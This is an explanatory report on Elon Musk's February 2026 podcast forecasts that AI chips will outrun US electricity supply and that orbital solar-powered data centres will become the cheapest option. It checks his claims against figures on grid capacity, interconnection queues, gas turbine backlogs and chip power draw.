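# Musk's February 2026 forecast that AI will outgrow Earth's power supply and move to orbit

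## What did Musk say on Cheeky Pint, and when does each claim fall due?

AI models run on specialised chips, which companies install by the hundred thousand in data centres. The largest data centres draw about a gigawatt (GW), or a billion watts; the whole United States uses about 500 GW on average. On 5 February 2026, Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the car maker Tesla, forecast that the chips would soon need more electricity than was available on Earth, and that AI would move to solar-powered satellites. He said that within 36 months, orbit would be the cheapest place to put AI.

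Musk made several forecasts with separate dates. The first, about power, falls due at the end of 2026. He didn't say that "the grid gives out in 30 to 36 months", though people often summarize his forecasts that way.

### The interview

Musk spoke on Cheeky Pint, a podcast on which John Collison, cofounder and president of the payments company Stripe, interviews founders over a drink. Dwarkesh Patel joined as second interviewer and also published the conversation on his own podcast. The three talked for about three hours. They discussed computing in space for the first 35 minutes and again at the end, when Musk made some of the most useful statements about dates.

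Three days earlier, SpaceX had announced that it was buying xAI, Musk's AI company. In his statement on the deal, Musk wrote that "terrestrial solutions" could not meet AI's demand for electricity, "even in the near term" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). SpaceX had also just applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites in the United States, to fly up to one million satellites as an "Orbital Data Center system". The FCC invited public comment on the application the day before the podcast, in *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

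A stock market listing was also on the way, and Musk told the hosts he had to be careful because "you can't hype companies that might go public". He had a lot to gain if listeners believed his forecasts, though that doesn't make them wrong.

### Why Musk thinks AI has to leave the ground

Patel opened by questioning whether the savings on energy would justify moving data centres to orbit. He said energy makes up only 10 to 15% of the cost of owning and running a data centre, and most of the rest is chips. Chips would also be hard to repair in orbit, he said, so each one might earn money for a shorter time.

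Musk answered that the problem is getting electricity at all, whatever its price. Chip output grows roughly exponentially, while electricity output everywhere except China is close to flat. If both trends continue, manufacturers will eventually make more chips than anyone can power.

The hosts suggested several ways around the power limit. Patel proposed solar power on the ground, where a steady terawatt (TW, a trillion watts) would take about four terawatts of panels, covering about 1% of US land. Musk replied that permits would be very hard to get, that US tariffs on imported panels run to several hundred percent, and that American factories make very few panels. Joining the grid is also slow, because a utility takes a year just to study a large new connection.

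Collison asked why data centres don't build their own power plants. xAI had done that for Colossus 2, its data centre in Memphis. By Musk's account, it had to connect many gas turbines, put the plant across the state line in Mississippi after permit trouble in Tennessee, and run power lines back to the data centre. He doubted that everyone could do the same, because turbine makers had sold out through 2030. He traced the backlog to the turbines' blades and vanes, which only three companies in the world cast. A buyer can get every other part 12 to 18 months sooner.

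He also thought outsiders underestimate how much power a chip needs. His example was the GB300, an Nvidia AI processor. Besides the chips, the site has to run networking, storage and ordinary processors. Cooling in the hottest hour of the year adds 40%, and spare generation to cover maintenance adds another 20 to 25%. Together these raise the requirement by about 70%. Musk's total was roughly a gigawatt of generating equipment for 330,000 GB300s, or about 3 kilowatts per chip.

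Musk argues that orbit avoids these problems. A solar panel there produces about five times as much power as the same panel on the ground because it loses no sunlight to night, clouds or the atmosphere. It also needs no batteries for overnight power, which he estimates makes the power ten times cheaper. The cells can be lighter and cheaper too, because they need little glass and no heavy frame to protect them from the weather.

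The ten-fold saving applies only to electricity, and by Patel's figure even free electricity would cut the total cost by at most 15%. Musk's cost forecast therefore also depends on cheap launches, which he stated as a condition ("the moment your cost of access to space becomes low"), and probably on a power shortage on the ground so severe that builders can't get electricity at any reasonable price.

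Patel asked why solving radiation and laser links, which are also hard engineering problems, would be easier than making more turbines. "Try doing it and then you'll see," Musk said, appealing to his experience at Memphis without comparing the two jobs. When Collison asked about building solar farms in Texas or Nevada for the next few data centres, Musk partly agreed. He called solar on Earth "a good way to go" and objected mainly to the time it takes to get land, permits, panels and batteries.

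His broadest statement, that "you can't scale very much on Earth", was also narrower than it sounds. Patel asked whether "very much" meant terawatts, and Musk said yes. One terawatt is twice the average electricity use of the United States. Someone could accept that AI on that scale will never be powered on Earth and still expect Earth's power supply to meet AI's needs well into the 2030s.

### The dates

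Musk predicted that space would become the cheapest place to put AI in 30 to 36 months, a forecast Patel used in the title of his transcript, *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space*. Musk expected the power shortage much sooner. He said chip production would probably outpace the ability to turn chips on "towards the end of this year". He repeated the point near the end of the interview, where he said he expected electricity to be the limit within about one year and chips to be the limit again in three to four years, once satellites had removed the power limit.

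*In 30 Months, the Cheapest Place for AI Will Be Space* (Harvey, 2026) shows how easily the two dates merged. It summarizes the argument as "we're running out of electricity", quotes the 36 months a few lines later, and leaves out the end of 2026. It also puts the return of the chip limit at five years. That number may come from Musk's separate remark that a new chip factory takes five years to reach full production.

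Anyone who believes the merged version will wait until 2029 to check a forecast that falls due this month. The merged version also hides a gap in Musk's timetable. If power runs short at the end of 2026 and orbit becomes the cheapest option between August 2028 and February 2029, the industry faces a shortage for the 20 to 26 months in between. Musk was counting on more power on the ground for that period. When Patel asked what he planned to do, he said his companies were trying to speed up electricity production, and that xAI would switch on more chips than its rivals because it is "good at hardware".

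Musk's five checkable claims are below, in the order they fall due. The quotations are from Cheeky Pint. He gave no date there for the solar factories, so the date for that claim comes from a talk in Davos two weeks earlier, which the World Economic Forum transcribed.

| Claim | Musk's words | Due | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-2026 claim | "The chip output will exceed the ability to turn chips on." | End of 2026 | AI chips made, against AI chips that have power |
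| 36-month claim | "the most economically compelling place to put AI will be space" | August 2028 to February 2029 | Full cost of the same computing in orbit and on the ground |
| Solar cells | "building towards 100 gigawatts a year of solar cell production" | About January 2029 | Yearly output of SpaceX's and Tesla's US factories |
| Launches | "SpaceX is gearing up to do 10,000 launches a year" | No date; his other figures imply 2029 to 2031 | Starship launches in a year |
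| Five-year claim | "more AI in space than the cumulative total on Earth" | About February 2031 | AI power launched in a year, against all AI power on the ground |

Musk made the end-2026 claim in a mild form, that "people are going to have real trouble" switching on their chips, and in a stronger one, with chips "piling up". He hedged both with "probably" or "my guess" and applied them only to large clusters. He exempted chips in cars and robots because owners can charge those machines at night, when the grid has spare capacity.

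He was surer of the 36-month claim ("mark my words"), but he worded it in two ways, as "by far the cheapest" and as "most economically compelling." The second is looser, since a company might pay more for a chip in orbit that runs this year than for one on the ground that waits two years for a power connection. The first wording makes the better test, and it is the one most people remember.

Musk's five-year claim is that the AI capacity launched in a single year will exceed all the capacity accumulated on the ground. The headline of Ma (2026), *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth*, gave a weaker version, comparing total capacity in orbit with total capacity on Earth. Patel put the world's AI computing at 20 to 25 GW in February 2026, and Musk expected launches of "a few hundred gigawatts per year" by 2031. A bad power shortage on Earth would make the claim easier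 to meet by limiting capacity on the ground. Musk also said he wanted 100 GW of power and matching chips "by 2030", which would leave about a year to reach several hundred.

Musk said in Davos that the SpaceX and Tesla teams were "separately" working towards 100 GW of solar a year in the United States and would need about three years. It was unclear whether he meant 100 GW each or combined. The effort may rely on Chinese equipment at first, as Fortune cited reports that Tesla was in talks to buy $2.9 billion of solar equipment from suppliers in China.

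Patel estimated that putting 100 GW in orbit would take about 10,000 flights of Starship, SpaceX's large rocket. Musk agreed and added that SpaceX might go to 20,000 or 30,000 flights a year. Ten thousand a year is one every 53 minutes. SpaceX made 165 orbital launches in 2025, a company record.

Musk assumed that each ton of satellite supports 100 kilowatts of computing, so a million tons would support 100 GW. Lifting a million tons takes 10,000 flights if each carries 100 tons. TechRepublic's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Merges With xAI in $1.25T Deal* reports that his merger statement used loads of about 200 tons a flight, which would halve the number of launches. Musk spoke of reaching a million tons "three or four years from now", and the launch dates in the table are based on that remark and on the five-year claim.

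### What an orbital data centre is

An orbital data centre is a satellite, or a large group of them, that carries AI chips and the solar panels to run them. The computing happens on board, and the satellites send the results to Earth, not power. Each satellite also needs a radiator, a panel that sheds the chips' heat as infrared light, because space has no air to carry the heat away.

SpaceX's *Starmind*, the page for its planned constellation, describes a first satellite design, AI1. It measures 70 metres from tip to tip, runs 120 kilowatts of computing on average and 150 at peak, and sends its results by laser through Starlink, SpaceX's internet satellites. Matching a one-gigawatt data centre would take about 8,300 AI1 satellites. SpaceX lists AI1 at 70 kilowatts per ton, 30% below the figure Musk used on the podcast.

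"It's always sunny in space" is nearly true for a satellite in a sun-synchronous orbit that follows the line between day and night. The orbit keeps the same angle to the sun all year, so the satellite almost never enters the Earth's shadow. In other orbits, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, satellites regularly pass through it. SpaceX applied for both sun-synchronous orbits and orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator. Musk answered on the podcast that a satellite can fly high enough to start getting clear of the shadow.

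Separate satellites are much better suited to running AI models than to training them. During training, the process that makes a model, thousands of chips adjust its internal numbers together and exchange data constantly, so they need very fast links. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question, and a small group of chips can often do it alone.

Patel asked whether the satellites would do training or inference. Musk said that "most AI will be inference" and that most of training already is. He was probably thinking of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Making the attempts is inference, and satellites could in principle divide that work among themselves, but the learning step still has to combine the results.

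### Power, energy and the size of the US grid

Power is the rate at which something uses or produces electricity, and energy is the amount it uses or produces over a period. A one-megawatt generator running at full output for an hour produces one megawatt-hour, as the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) explains in *What is the difference between electric generation capacity and electricity generation?* Data centre companies quote power because their chips run day and night. Utilities report a year's output as energy, which can be converted to average power by dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year.

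US power plants generated about 4,429 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to the EIA's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*. That is an average of 506 GW, so Musk's "half a terawatt" is right. Their combined capacity, the most they could produce at one moment, was 1,281 GW.

A plant's capacity factor is its average output as a share of its maximum. North American Clean Energy, a trade magazine, reported the EIA's figures for 2025: 24.4% for large solar farms, 34.2% for wind, 48.7% for coal, 58.4% for gas and 91.0% for nuclear. A data centre that draws one gigawatt around the clock would need about 4.1 GW of solar panels, plus batteries. Patel's figure of four terawatts of panels for one terawatt of supply came from this ratio. Operators often turn gas plants down because demand is low, so a gas plant serving a single data centre could average much more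 than 58% of its maximum output.

The solar figure also allows a rough check of Musk's "five times". A panel in permanent sunlight has a capacity factor near 100%, about 4.1 times that of a solar farm on the ground. Musk said in Davos that having no atmosphere adds 30%, and multiplying 4.1 by 1.3 gives 5.3.

Musk was further off on peak demand. He said that peak power production in the United States is over 1,000 GW against an average of 500, which would leave another 500 GW to generate at night. His peak figure is closer to what the plants could produce in theory than to the most they have had to deliver. The EIA's *U.S. electricity peak demand set new records twice in July* gives the record at the time as 759 GW across the 48 adjoining states, on 29 July 2025. That is about 250 GW above the average, half the gap Musk described. The country has more capacity than that peak required, but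 151 GW of the total is solar, which produces nothing at night.

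## Is the electricity grid running out of room for AI?

Musk's end-2026 claim depends on electricity output staying close to flat everywhere except China. That was largely true of the United States until about 2023. American electricity use has since grown by roughly 2% a year, still far slower than AI. In most hours of the year, the country could generate much more power than it does. But it is short of spare power in the busiest hours, and of the wires and equipment to bring power to where AI companies want it.

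### Is electricity output flat outside China?

Americans used almost the same amount of electricity in 2023 as in 2005, according to the Works in Progress essay *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). Use then reached record highs in 2024 and 2025, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news summary *US Power Use To Beat Record Highs In 2026 And 2027* (2026). Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026) reports that the US Energy Information Administration expects use to grow by 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027. The agency expects faster growth of 3.7% in 2026 in the commercial sector, which includes data centres.

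Generation is growing at a similar rate. EconoTimes' *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027* (2026) reports that the EIA expects almost 4,390 billion kilowatt-hours in 2026, up 2.7%. (The 4,429 billion for 2025 in the previous section is higher because it also counts plants that factories and other businesses run for themselves.) The increase of about 115 billion kilowatt-hours, or 13 GW on average, would run about a dozen of the largest data centres around the clock if nothing else used it. The EIA expects growth of only 1.2% in 2027, or about 6 GW.

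Musk's description fits the European Union, which generates less electricity than it did in 2008, but not India, where output more than doubled between 2010 and 2024. China's output also more than doubled over those years, from a much larger base.

Flat output is also weak evidence that a country can't produce more. Power plants have to match what people are using from moment to moment, so when use stops growing, generation stops growing too. American electricity use last grew by 5% a year or more between the 1950s and the 1970s, when households were buying air conditioners, refrigerators and washing machines. The country may be able to return to that rate, but probably not quickly. *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) quotes Rob Gramlich, president of the consultancy Grid Strategies, as saying that utilities "got out of practice on building new infrastructure" after about 25 years of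 little growth.

Developers added 53 GW of generating capacity in 2025, the most since 2002, and planned another 86 GW for 2026, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Most of the planned capacity is solar panels and batteries, so its average output will be much lower than 86 GW. The table below multiplies each planned addition by its capacity factor for 2025.

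| Type | Planned for 2026 (GW) | Capacity factor | Average output (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43.4 | 24.4% | 10.6 |
| Batteries | 24 | None, since they only store power | 0 |
| Wind | 11.8 | 34.2% | 4.0 |
| Gas | 6.3 | 58.4% | 3.7 |
| All types | 86 | | About 18 |

A record year of building would therefore add about 18 GW of average output, if developers finish everything they planned and no old plants close. The batteries are still useful because they can store midday solar power for the evening, when demand is often higher.

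Some of the growth had occurred by the summer. Gas plants generated a record 722 billion kilowatt-hours in the four months to September, 4% more than a year earlier, and renewables generated 380 billion, up 13%, according to EconoTimes' *US natural gas power generation hits summer record, EIA says* (2026). Together they produced about 24 GW more on average than in the previous summer. Part of this increase probably replaced coal. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that coal's share of generation will fall from 17% to 16% this year.

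### How much electricity do data centres use?

Published estimates of current electricity use by US data centres differ by about a factor of two. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from the power industry's research institute, EPRI, puts it at 4 to 5% of US electricity, or an average of 20 to 25 GW. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* gives 366 billion kilowatt-hours for 2025, which is about 8% of US electricity, or an average of 42 GW. A separate S&P Global estimate (2026) puts grid power for data centres at 64.4 GW in 2025, up 25% in a year. That figure includes cryptocurrency mining and is probably the most they could draw at one moment.

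EPRI expects data centres to use 9 to 17% of US electricity by 2030. At today's level of generation, that would be 46 to 86 GW, or roughly 20 to 65 GW more than they use now. The range is 60% higher than in EPRI's previous scenarios.

The energy research firm BloombergNEF has raised its forecast even faster. In December 2025 it projected that US data centres would need 106 GW by 2035, 36% more than it had forecast seven months before, according to ITPro's *US data center power demand forecast to hit 106GW by 2035*. By July 2026 its figure for 2035 was 194 GW, as TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) reports. That is about 2.5 times its forecast from little more than a year earlier. Utilities build lines and plants that last for decades and recover the cost from their customers, so they understandably hesitate to build for forecasts that change this quickly.

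### Why can a grid with electricity to spare refuse a new user?

Works in Progress argues that America has enough electricity for its data centres but has trouble getting it to them. The country's power plants could produce about two and a half times their average output. Researchers at the University of Houston point out that customers use less than half of the system's capacity over a year because utilities build for rare spikes in demand, such as the hottest summer days. In Texas, 42% of the capacity on the main grid went unused for half of 2024.

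A data centre runs day and night, so it can't simply use that idle capacity. It adds as much to demand at the yearly peak as it does at three in the morning, and the grid operator has to supply everyone at that peak.

PJM, the largest US grid operator, already has trouble securing enough power. It serves an area stretching from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina, and it holds auctions in which it pays power plants to commit to being available in a later year. Its auction for 2028/2029 fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement, according to EconoTimes' *EIA Sees U.S. Electric-Power-Sector Generation Near 4,390 Billion Kilowatthours in 2026* (2026). The requirement includes a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather, so a shortfall of that size shrinks the reserve but doesn't by itself mean blackouts. ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, forecasts that it won't have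 enough power to meet demand in the summer of 2028.

Power also has to reach the right place. When the lines out of a region with cheap power are full, the grid operator has to turn on more expensive plants closer to the customers. This congestion and similar inefficiencies cost the United States $11.5 billion in 2023, Works in Progress reports. The shortage appears to be local. For 2026, the EIA expects wholesale prices to rise 41% in PJM's region and fall 23% at the main Northwest trading hub, while most other hubs stay fairly stable. Bad weather explains some of the national price increase, but a general shortage would raise prices nearly everywhere.

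Data centres tend to cluster, which makes the local problem worse. S&P Global forecasts that their power demand will grow by 36% in Texas in 2026, to 13.5 GW, and by more than half in Ohio and Iowa.

A large user also needs transformers, which reduce the high voltage of long-distance lines to a level that a building can use. Manufacturers often take two years or more to deliver the biggest ones. "You need the electrical transformers to run the AI transformers," Musk said on Cheeky Pint, punning on the name of the type of neural network behind most AI models.

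Political opposition can also stop a project that is technically feasible. Arshad reports that voters rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. Other customers have some reason to object, because data centres paid only 38% of the infrastructure costs tied to their growth in 2025, according to a Cornell University study of four grids that she also cites.

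### What does it take to connect a large data centre?

The process is similar across the country. For a data centre that wants a gigawatt, it goes roughly like this:

1. The developer applies, pays a deposit and shows that it has land to build on. Its request joins a queue, and the grid operator usually handles requests in order of arrival.
2. Engineers simulate the grid at peak demand with the new data centre added. They look for lines and transformers that would overload, and estimate the cost of upgrading them. Musk said this study takes a year.
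3. The developer sees the estimate and decides whether to continue. Almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this stage.
4. The engineers work out the physical connection to the site and quote a price for that too. If the developer accepts, it signs an interconnection agreement. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time since the first request was 34 months.
5. The utility orders equipment and builds the upgrades. By 2023 the median wait for the whole process was 55 months, compared with less than 20 in 2005, so this step probably takes most of two years.
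6. The data centre starts to draw power, sometimes only a little at first. xAI's first Memphis site could reportedly take just 8 megawatts from the grid when it opened in 2024, so xAI installed gas turbines to run it while the utility finished the upgrades.

The withdrawal rate and the median times, which come from Works in Progress, are for power plants. These wait in a separate but similar queue, so a data centre may get through faster or slower. The insurance broker Howden has found that power constraints can add as much as 72 months to the time it takes to build a data centre (Lisay, 2026, *Data center power demand is outpacing the grid tenfold*). Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Fortune that she expects 50 to 60% of projects to take longer than the one to two years their developers are counting on.

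Much of the delay comes from projects that nobody will ever build. In October 2025, requests from data centres to join the Texas grid totalled 143.5 GW, while the grid's record demand was 85.9 GW. Some developers apply before they have customers, and some apply in several places for the same project to compare offers. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini (2026), two thirds of electricity executives thought about a fifth of data centre requests would never turn into demand. That may be too low if power plants are any guide, since their developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they've submitted since 2000.

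Each withdrawal can also delay the projects behind it. Engineers study a project assuming that the utility will build the upgrades that earlier projects need. If an earlier developer pulls out, the utility may never build those upgrades, and the engineers have to repeat their studies of later projects. In one extreme case, a repeat study raised a wind farm's bill for grid upgrades from $33.5 million to $99 million when the farm was already running.

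Grid operators have responded by raising deposits and by studying projects in groups, so that one withdrawal does less damage. Works in Progress proposes also auctioning places in a fast lane, on the theory that developers with real customers would outbid speculators. An auction seems sensible, but it would shorten only the wait for studies, not the wait for transformers and lines.

The essay's main claim is that the country has the electricity but can't deliver it. This is true of the total over a year, but less true of peak hours in PJM's region, where the operator is short of power plants as well as wires. The two problems overlap because many of the plants PJM needs are waiting in its own queue. PJM's suppliers paid $14.7 billion in its 2025 auction, up from $2.2 billion the year before. By the essay's figures, they would have paid 63% less if 30% of the renewable projects stuck in the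 queue had been connected.

AI companies can also afford to pay a lot to get around these limits. By Patel's figure for energy costs, paying twice the normal price for power would add only 10 to 15% to the total cost of a data centre. The extra money can pay for batteries, new lines and other customers' agreement to use less, though Musk is right that it can't produce a transformer overnight. Levitt and Giuffre, writing for S&P Global, expect demand from data centres to outgrow what the grid can generate and carry, but say this doesn't mean the demand will go unmet. They say anyone who can supply power when and where it is scarcest will be able to charge more.

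### Could data centres switch off in the busiest hours?

If the shortage lasts only a few hours at a time, a data centre could avoid most of it by drawing less power from the grid in those hours. It could pause work that isn't urgent, send that work to another region, or run on batteries and backup generators. The utility could then connect the data centre without first building enough plants and lines to meet the year's peak demand.

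Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) how much constant new demand US grid regions could take on without exceeding the peaks they already plan for. They used hourly demand records from 22 regions, which cover about 95% of US peak demand. Together, the regions could take 76 GW if the new users cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, or 126 GW if they cut it by 1%.

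Seventy-six gigawatts is more than the increase in EPRI's highest scenario for 2030. A cut of 0.25% is equivalent to shutting down completely for about 22 hours a year, though in practice a data centre would make smaller cuts spread over more hours. This looks like a very good trade for an AI company, since waiting another year for a full connection would mean losing all of that year's computing instead of 0.25% of it.

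However, the estimate has a large gap because it tests whether a region has enough generation, but not whether the lines to a particular site could carry the power. A data centre at the end of a full line would have to cut its power use much more often, or wait for the line to be upgraded anyway. The existing plants would also have to run for many more hours each year and burn more fuel.

Texas already has a similar arrangement for power plants. ERCOT lets a new plant connect before the utility has finished the upgrades if the plant agrees to turn off when the lines are full. According to Works in Progress, this is a large part of why projects get through ERCOT's queue faster than through any other. Developers elsewhere can ask for the same deal, but 87% of the capacity requested is for slower, guaranteed connections. A plant that accepts interruptions gives up payments for promising to be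 available at peak times. Flexible data centres would probably spread faster if utilities rewarded them with an earlier connection, since their owners care most about speed.

### Is demand ten times supply?

In November 2026 TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reported that demand from US data centres "currently outstrips supply by ten times". If that were literally true, about nine in ten data centres would have no power.

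The number almost certainly comes from Howden, whose analysis Lisay covered on the same day. Howden compared growth rates. Arshad reports that since 2000 the power going to data centres has grown by an average of 19% a year and US grid capacity by 2%. The first rate is nearly ten times the second, and TechRadar seems to have mistaken this for the ratio of demand to supply.

The ratio is also less alarming than it looks, because data centres started small. Howden puts them at 64 GW in 2025, about 5% of US grid capacity. Growth of 19% on 64 GW is 12 GW a year, and growth of 2% on the country's 1,281 GW is 26 GW a year. By Howden's figures, then, the grid is still adding about twice as much capacity each year as data centres are adding demand. If both rates continued, data centres' annual additions would catch up with the grid's around 2030. The comparison somewhat overstates the room available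 to data centres, since much of the new capacity is solar and other customers need part of it.

Howden also calculated that if data centres kept growing at current rates but stayed at the same 5% share of the grid, they would have to get up to 58% of their power, about 110 GW, from elsewhere by 2030. Howden considers that unlikely.

Other forecasts support Musk better than the tenfold figure does. Energy Central's *U.S. Peak Load Growth to Soar Principally Due to Data Centers* reports a Grid Strategies forecast that US peak demand will rise by 166 GW by 2030, with about 90 GW of that from data centres. A couple of years earlier, utilities were planning for a total rise of 38 GW. Allowing for speculative and double-counted projects reduces the data-centre portion to 60 to 65 GW, which would still be more than PJM or ERCOT could absorb without a lot of building.

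SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, forecasts much faster growth. It expects the United States to add 21 GW of data centres in 2026 and annual additions to reach 84 GW by 2030. If the data centres added in 2026 averaged two thirds of their maximum power, they would use 14 GW. That is most of the 18 GW that new power plants would supply if developers built everything they planned. If the grid kept growing at about its present pace, it couldn't supply four times as much new data centre capacity each year. SemiAnalysis therefore expects on-site power to run well over half of new US data centres from 2028. It agrees with Musk that the grid will fall short, but doesn't expect this to stop data centre growth.

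The credit rating agency Moody's expects a far smaller build-out. It estimates that data centres will need 45 GW of new generation through 2030, at a cost of $110 billion, according to The Straits Times' *America’s AI boom needs $140b in new power plants, new estimate shows* (2026). (The headline figure is in Singapore dollars.) More than 30 GW of the 45 GW would come from gas. Developers planned to add almost twice that total in 2026 alone, but only 6.3 GW of the planned capacity was gas.

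Moody's and SemiAnalysis disagree mostly about how many data centres companies will build. If Moody's is right, the grid's problem is mainly queues and peak hours, which better rules and flexible data centres could greatly ease. If SemiAnalysis is right, the grid will be too small for AI well before 2030 even with those changes. Neither forecast implies that the grid as a whole had no room left at the end of 2026.

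### Will AI outgrow the energy that reaches Earth?

Musk also made a much longer-term argument for space. Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's energy, he said, so a civilization that wants a meaningful share of it has to leave the planet. His fraction is right, since the Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts reach Earth.

He then said that harnessing a millionth of the Sun's output would give about 100,000 times as much electricity as the world generates today, "give or take an order of magnitude". The world generates about 3.5 × 10¹² watts on average. A millionth of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10²⁰ watts, which is about 100 million times as much. Musk's number was too low by a factor of a thousand, more than the factor of ten he allowed for. It would be about right for a billionth of the Sun's output, so he may have mixed up the two.

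The mistake doesn't weaken his argument. Even 100,000 times today's electricity is about twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so solar power on the ground couldn't supply it. He expects rockets from Earth to launch at most about a terawatt of AI a year, and wants to build satellites on the Moon after that.

But this limit is a long way off. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 50,000 times as much power as the world's electricity supply. If electricity output grew by 3% a year, it would take more than 350 years to match that. At 20% a year, it would still take about 60. Solar panels on the ground could capture only a small part of the sunlight, which brings the limit closer, but a terawatt of AI would need power equal to less than a hundred-thousandth of the total.

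## Can data centres build their own power plants instead?

John Collison suggested on Cheeky Pint that if joining the grid takes years, a data centre could build its own power plant next door. Musk doubted that many others could follow xAI in doing this, because gas turbines were sold out through 2030.

The turbine backlog has grown since Musk spoke. But it is worst for large turbines, and developers can instead use small turbines, gas engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. Most of these cost more or pollute more than a large gas plant, but AI companies can afford the extra cost.

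### Why are turbine blades so hard to make?

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it, and sends the hot exhaust through rows of blades, which spin a shaft that drives a generator. Fixed vanes between the rows steer the exhaust onto the next blades. The blades and vanes of large turbines have to work at 1,650 to 1,980°C, about 440 degrees above the melting point of their metal, according to *马斯克解决发电瓶颈！SpaceX要自产“燃气轮机叶片”* (Dong, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology site The Information. The parts withstand this heat because cooler air flows through narrow channels inside them and a ceramic coating protects the outside.

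A foundry makes a blade roughly like this:

1. Workers mould a ceramic core in the shape of the cooling channels.
2. They inject wax around the core to make a wax copy of the blade.
3. They dip the copy in liquid ceramic many times, letting each coat dry, until it has a thick shell.
4. They melt out the wax and bake the shell, which leaves a hollow mould with the core still inside.
5. In a vacuum furnace, they pour in a molten nickel alloy and slowly lower the mould out of the heat, so that the metal solidifies from one end to the other. The blade then consists of long crystals running along its length, or of a single crystal. Ordinary metal has many small crystals, and at these temperatures it would slowly stretch and crack where they meet.
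6. They break off the shell, dissolve the core and X-ray the blade for flaws.

If the core shifts or a stray crystal forms, the blade is scrap, and both faults are more likely in big blades. A new foundry needs special furnaces and people who have learned from experience which settings work. Turbine makers also test a new supplier's blades at length before using them, because one broken blade can wreck a whole turbine. It therefore probably takes several years to get from deciding to build a foundry to large-scale production.

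The foundries also have a commercial reason to be careful, because one that expands for AI could end up with idle furnaces if the boom ends. Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026) points out that the industry had too much capacity for making turbines for much of the past decade.

Musk said only three companies in the world cast these parts. According to Dong, The Information counted four. One is Precision Castparts, and the others are probably Howmet, Consolidated Precision Products and Doncasters. Musk's point still holds, because four suppliers with full order books are hardly better for a buyer than three.

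### Are turbines really sold out through 2030?

GE Vernova, one of the three big turbine makers, had 83 GW of gas turbines under contract at the end of 2025, up from 62 GW three months earlier. By the middle of 2026 it had 116 GW and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). In November, *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (ServerNews, 2026) reported that the company expected at least 130 GW by the end of the year, and an average price per kilowatt almost 50% higher than in 2025.

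The other two big makers are Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi. The table uses figures from Turbomachinery Magazine and Jaffe's *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (2026).

| Maker | Backlog in mid-2026 | Output | Wait for a new order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW | 20 GW a year from the third quarter of 2026, 24 GW in 2028, 30 GW in 2030 | Until 2031 |
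| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 15 to 16 GW in 2026 | About three years |
| Mitsubishi | 32 to 35 GW | Plans to double its 2024 capacity | No figure given |

Musk was right about GE Vernova, whose chief executive, Scott Strazik, said in July that its order book for 2031 was also more than half full. Musk was too pessimistic about Siemens Energy, where a customer ordering in August 2026 could expect a turbine in 2029. Buyers are also turning to other makers, and South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of US orders, according to a ServerNews headline.

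More than half of GE Vernova's backlog, 63 GW, consists of reservations rather than firm orders. Some customers with reservations may drop out, as many developers drop out of the queue for grid connections, and others could then get their turbines sooner. But customers converted 10 GW of reservations into orders in the second quarter alone.

All three companies are expanding. GE Vernova is mostly refitting its existing factories, where it had installed about 325 new machines by the middle of the year. It must expect the foundries to expand too, since it can't deliver 50% more turbines without more blades. Moses Sutton, an analyst at BNP Paribas whom Jaffe cites, thinks GE Vernova will carry out the plan only if enough future orders become firm.

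Whether all this is enough depends on how much AI companies build. Moody's expects US data centres to need a little over 30 GW of new gas power through 2030, which is less than the turbine capacity GE Vernova and Siemens Energy can now make in a year. But SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 84 GW of data centres in 2030 alone. The two manufacturers will probably make about 50 GW of turbines that year for the whole world, so if SemiAnalysis is right, most of the power would have to come from other sources.

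### How much power does an AI chip need?

Musk's estimate of about 3 kilowatts of generating equipment per GB300 seems to be rounded up. A moment earlier on Cheeky Pint, he had said that 110,000 GB300s need roughly 300 megawatts, or 2.7 kilowatts each.

Musk's figure of 2.7 kilowatts per chip includes an extra 40% for peak cooling and a further 20 to 25% for maintenance. Removing the cooling allowance leaves about 1.95 kilowatts, and removing the maintenance allowance as well leaves about 1.6. This should be the power for one chip plus its share of the networking, storage and ordinary processors.

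The chip alone is rated at 1.4 kilowatts, so Musk left only 0.2 kilowatts for everything else, which seems too little. Server makers list a full rack of 72 GB300s at roughly 130 to 140 kilowatts, or 1.8 to 1.9 per chip, not including storage or the network between racks. But his 40% for cooling is probably generous, because liquid cools these racks efficiently. Starting from 1.9 kilowatts and adding 20% for cooling and 20% for spare generators also gives 2.7 kilowatts, so his total is reasonable even if some of his steps are off.

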